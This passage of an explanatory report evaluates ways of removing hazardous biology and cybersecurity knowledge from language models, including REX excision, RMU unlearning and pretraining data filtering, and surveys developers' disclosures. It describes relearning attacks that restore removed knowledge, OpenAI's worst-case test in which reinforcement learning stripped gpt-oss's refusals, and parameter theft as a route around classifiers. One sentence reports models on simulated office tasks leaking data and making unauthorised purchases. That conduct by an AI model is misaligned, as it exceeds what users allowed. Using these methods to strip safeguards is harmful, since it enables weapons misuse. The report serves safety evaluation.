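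### Comparison with nine other methods

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods that change a model's existing parameters, including RMU, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. They tuned each method separately and excluded it if it lowered any of four general scores to less than half of the original. Gradient ascent failed this test in every experiment. Before further training, REX had the lowest hazardous score of the methods that passed in three of the six experiments, and was within five points of the lowest in the other three.

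They then fine-tuned all the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, and calculated how much of the original removal was left. They call this the *kept share*:

$$\text{kept share}=\frac{W_{\text{original}}-W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{original}}-W_{\text{before}}}$$

$W_{\text{original}}$ is the original model's WMDP score, and the other two are the edited model's scores before and after fine-tuning. For biology on Qwen3.5, the calculation for REX is

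$$\frac{83.2-42.8}{83.2-32.4}=\frac{40.4}{50.8}\approx 80\%$$

Under RMU, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, a kept share of about 13%. On Gemma 4, REX kept 83% and RMU kept 36%. Intern-S2 was much less stable. Its score under REX rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, a kept share of 53%, and RMU kept only 3%.

A high kept share means little if a method removed almost nothing to begin with. Negative preference optimisation lowered Qwen3.5's biology score by only 6.8 points, and fine-tuning lowered it slightly further, so the method's kept share is 106%. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing REX's share only with those of the two strongest methods in each experiment. The final scores are a simpler measure, and REX had the lowest in all six experiments. It scored 19.5 to 33.2 points below the best alternative in biology and 1.5 to 13.3 points below it in cybersecurity.

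The order of the steps, however, tilts the comparison in REX's favour. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the nine other models after unlearning. For REX, they reattached the added experts before fine-tuning and removed them again at the end. A company could do this with its own model before releasing it, and the same training run would also produce a full version for vetted users. After fine-tuning, the full versions scored only 2.3 to 6.0 points below the original models with the same training. But a company could also apply RMU as its last step before release, as Li and colleagues had suggested, and the comparison doesn't include that option.

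### Fine-tuning the public model without its added experts

People who download the public version don't have the added experts, so they would have to fine-tune it without them. One of Jin and colleagues' ablations comes close to this situation. They gave the excised and cleaned model the same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning without reattaching anything, then measured its biology score again.

| What they fine-tuned | Intern-S2 | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 |
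|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with cleanup only | 33.3% → 81.0% | 41.6% → 78.8% | 48.5% → 71.5% |
| Excised and cleaned model | 29.6% → 64.6% | 32.4% → 63.0% | 33.6% → 55.7% |
| The same model with the added experts attached, then excised | 29.6% → 55.0% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

Without the added experts, the kept share falls from 80% to 40% on Qwen3.5, from 53% to 35% on Intern-S2, and from 83% to 51% on Gemma 4. The two models with scores of 63% and 65% scored well above what always choosing the longest answer would give, so they retained a good deal of the biology.

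Two of these results almost exactly match the scores after excision alone. Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% after excision and 63.0% after cleanup and fine-tuning, and Intern-S2 scored 64.3% and 64.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have fully reversed the cleanup while leaving the effect of excision intact. Gemma 4 is an exception. Its score stayed about 15 points below its 70.2% after excision, so part of the cleanup's effect must have survived.

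This is the best evidence so far that cutting parameters from an existing model can remove something that harmless training doesn't bring back. In all three cases, the original model given only the cleanup ended about 16 points higher in biology. But the lasting effect is much smaller than the headline figures, at around 20 points for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and the models also lost a lot of ordinary biology knowledge. In cybersecurity, all three models ended at about 36% when fine-tuned without the added experts. On Gemma 4, that was no better than RMU and one of the other methods.

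It is less clear why fine-tuning works better with the added experts attached. Jin and colleagues think the router sends text related to the hazardous subject to those experts, so the updates from that text are made there and are removed with them. But they had removed the life-science material from the fine-tuning data, so there can't have been much related text. Another possibility is that the added experts compensate for the damage from RMU while they are attached. Fine-tuning would then have fewer errors to correct in the rest of the model and would be less likely to undo the scrambling.

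Leaving out life science also makes this a mild test. Jin and colleagues didn't fine-tune an excised model on biology papers, which is probably the first thing an attacker would try. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared both kinds of training on a range of unlearned models and found that training on the removed subject restored more of it than training on other subjects did. Jin and colleagues also used a single, low learning rate, whereas Lee and colleagues tried ten. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million tokens from the hazardous subject itself, while the excised Intern-S2 and Qwen3.5 regained more than 30 points from a smaller amount of text that contained no life science.

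## What developers disclose about released models

Jin and colleagues edited models that companies had already released. To learn whether the companies do anything similar, outsiders can rely only on what the companies publish, mostly in model cards and system cards, the documents on training and safety that accompany a release. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues criticized how little these documents contain. Several developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pre-training data, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

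Stella Biderman, who worked on that study, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that large companies could easily afford such filtering, but that outsiders don't know whether they do it. She thinks they keep quiet for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright claims.

### Open-weight and hosted models

These details matter less for hosted models, whose users send prompts to the company's servers and never receive the parameters. The company decides who may fine-tune the model and on what data. It can run separate classifiers on prompts and answers, and it can close an account or replace the model when somebody finds a weakness. As long as these controls work, suppressing harmful content may be enough, without removing it from the model.

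Anyone who downloads the published parameters of an open-weight model can retrain it and run it without a filter. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can no longer add safeguards or revoke access after such a release. In a blog post about their study, O'Brien and colleagues write that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when users have no access to the model except through interfaces that the developer monitors.

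Removal could still be useful in a hosted model. Classifiers miss some attacks, and a thief who copies the parameters gets the model without the classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues also mention safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. If many kinds of retraining failed to restore a dangerous ability in a hosted model, its developer would have strong evidence that the model lacks that ability, and could rely less on blocking every bad request.

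For an open-weight model, the benefit of removal also depends on what other companies have released. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI concluded that the release wouldn't significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because existing ones were already close. By the same reasoning, removing hazardous knowledge from one open model achieves little while an equally capable open model still has it. This weakens a single developer's reason to remove such knowledge, but it doesn't weaken the case for all developers removing it.

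### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, in August 2025. According to the model card, the company filtered harmful content out of the pre-training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The card does not explain how these filters work or give the amount of data they removed.

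Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's companion paper, that OpenAI also roughly halved several biology-related datasets. To test the effect, they compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests but whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same data as for gpt-oss, and expected it to do better than gpt-oss in biology. It didn't, and they conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect.

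This is a rare case of a developer measuring what a change to the training data did to a released model. The result was negative, but it is weak evidence against filtering in general. A fact that appeared in a thousand documents would still appear in about 500 after the data was halved, which is plenty for a large model to learn from. The two models may also differ in ways that hide a small effect. The comparison concerns the halved datasets, so it provides little evidence about the CBRN filters.

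OpenAI also tested what an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of several million dollars could do with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it to search the web and solve biology tasks, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions.

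The released model scored zero on written questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than human experts. But the retrained model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it scored below o3, a hosted model, on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

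These results show that refusal training gives an open-weight model little protection. They can't show whether the filters removed any knowledge, because Wallace and colleagues had no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to attack in the same way. The results also suggest that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since halving that text made so little difference, but the researchers didn't test this. Their attack used reinforcement learning on tasks, whereas most relearning tests train the model further on text prediction.

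OpenAI also reports in the model card that every model it tested scored above the average human baseline of 40% on virology troubleshooting questions. A filter that had removed most virology should have made that difficult, but OpenAI ran the test with web browsing, which can supply the missing facts.

OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss to classify content and released the resulting models with open weights too. It did not repeat the worst-case tests because, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, the new training included no additional biology or cybersecurity data. This seems reasonable, because the earlier tests already assumed that an attacker would remove the model's refusals.

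### Anthropic's filtering study

The most detailed account of filtering from a large developer concerns models built for research. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs of models that Anthropic trained from scratch, one on ordinary data and the other on data without documents about CBRN weapons. The researchers drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

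They first tried several kinds of classifier. The one that needed the least compute matched a list of dangerous names, and another prompted a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules. A third compared two models' predictions, since a model trained on CBRN text should predict similar text unusually well. They had no labelled documents for testing, so they generated some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions from MMLU and harmful ones from WMDP. On these documents, the large model with written rules achieved an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples achieved 0.94. Only the smaller model took little enough compute to run over the whole corpus.

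When Chen and colleagues used the large model to recheck what the small one had flagged, the filter stopped working. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude had written. A high score on synthetic examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will work on a real corpus.

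The small classifier alone did better. At the threshold they chose, it lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing gives 25%, they describe this as a reduction of a third:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

Scores on MMLU, code and prose did not fall significantly. Maths results were noisier, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others.

The drop is larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points, but even the unfiltered model had very little relevant knowledge. In biology, both models scored well below what they would have scored by always choosing the longest answer. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold after trying several, which may have made the result look somewhat better than it would on a fresh test. They describe the models only as medium-sized, don't report what share of the corpus they deleted, and leave relearning to future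 work. They also don't name any released Claude model trained on the filtered data. Rathi and Radford's study of token filtering, which also has an author at Anthropic, likewise used research models.

### The documents of 2026

The newer documents give no more detail about filtering than those O'Brien and colleagues criticised, and some give less. In the GPT-5 system card from 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used its Moderation API and safety classifiers to help keep harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors, out of its training data. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which gives reducing personal information as the only purpose.

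The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal ones. It does not give the amount of content removed, although the model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it from Common Crawl. The form for these summaries covers only the removal of illegal content, which excludes most of the material relevant here, including most insults and virology papers.

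Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its open-weight Gemma 4 models, states that filtering "may also involve" removing pornographic or violent content and child sexual abuse material. This wording doesn't establish that Google removed any. Google did state in the model card for the earlier Gemma 3 that it had filtered child sexual abuse material at multiple stages of preparing the data. According to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, Google also removed unsafe or toxic model outputs from the examples it used to turn Gemma 4 into a chatbot.

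All of this concerns offensive or illegal material. Google's summary doesn't mention hazardous biology. Before editing Gemma 4, Jin and colleagues found that it scored 78.9% on WMDP's biology questions, so the model learned most of what that test covers despite whatever filtering Google did.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic mentions several filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". It used the same phrase in the 2025 Claude 4 card, which Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes. CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on openness, gave Anthropic 0 out of 1 each for disclosing its data-processing methods, their purpose, and how it carries them out. Anthropic had told CRFM that the last two were proprietary. It could have earned the first point by listing all its processing steps, without giving figures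 on how much each one removed.

The table compares what developers report about filtering in four releases.

| Model | Harmful content named | Stage | Amount removed | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (2025, open-weight) | CBRN material, especially hazardous biology | Pre-training | About half of several biology datasets | No substantial effect from the halving |
| Gemma 4 (2026, open-weight) | Possibly pornographic, violent and child abuse material | Data preparation | Not given | Not given |
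| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (2026, hosted) | None | Throughout training | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026, hosted) | Illegal content | Before training | Not given | Not given |

O'Brien and colleagues' complaint therefore still largely holds. The main exceptions are the gpt-oss paper, which gives a rough amount and comparison, and Chen and colleagues' study, which properly measures the effect of filtering, but on models that nobody outside Anthropic uses.

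### Unlearning and parameter removal

None of these developers mentions cutting parameters or unlearning content from a released model in their statements about training and safeguards. A company could do either without announcing it, and smaller developers may have published such models. The closest examples are O'Brien and colleagues' models, which anyone can download. Some combine filtered data with circuit breaking, but all are small research models without the training that makes a chatbot useful.

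One likely reason is that a company with a hosted model can restrict access without changing its parameters. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5 to everyone, with extra classifiers that detect requests about subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Jin and colleagues' REX also produces a full and a public version, but it deletes experts from the public one. Classifiers are easier to update after release, and they leave the full model intact for users who need it.

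However, the knowledge stays in the model's parameters. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it says it can't be fully confident that the model is this capable. It also thinks a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the parameters.

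### No unfiltered twin

Anthropic's assessment shows that its data filtering, whatever it covered, didn't remove enough to keep the model below the threshold. The filtering may still have made Mythos 5 less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. To measure the difference, Anthropic would need to train a second model in the same way on unfiltered data, and for a large model that means paying for another full training run. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train. A developer could instead train pairs of small models, as Chen and colleagues did, but the effect of filtering might be different at full size.

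Released models combine several safeguards, and some are much easier to test separately than others. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated office tasks, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy lowered the rate of unintended outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. OpenAI could measure the policy's effect because it can remove the policy and run the same model again.

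Even without the policy, Astra did far better than Sol. OpenAI attributes Astra's improved alignment to changes throughout training, from what went into the pre-training data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. The company can't take the pre-training data out of a finished model, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

Tests of harmful content have the same problem. A chatbot that doesn't explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous may lack the knowledge or may have learned to refuse, or, in a hosted product, a classifier may have blocked the answer. Developers can rule out the classifier by testing the model alone, and can largely rule out refusal by testing a version trained to comply, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Anthropic did in some of its biology tests. If that version still can't answer, the knowledge may be missing, but it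 may never have been in the training text, even before filtering.
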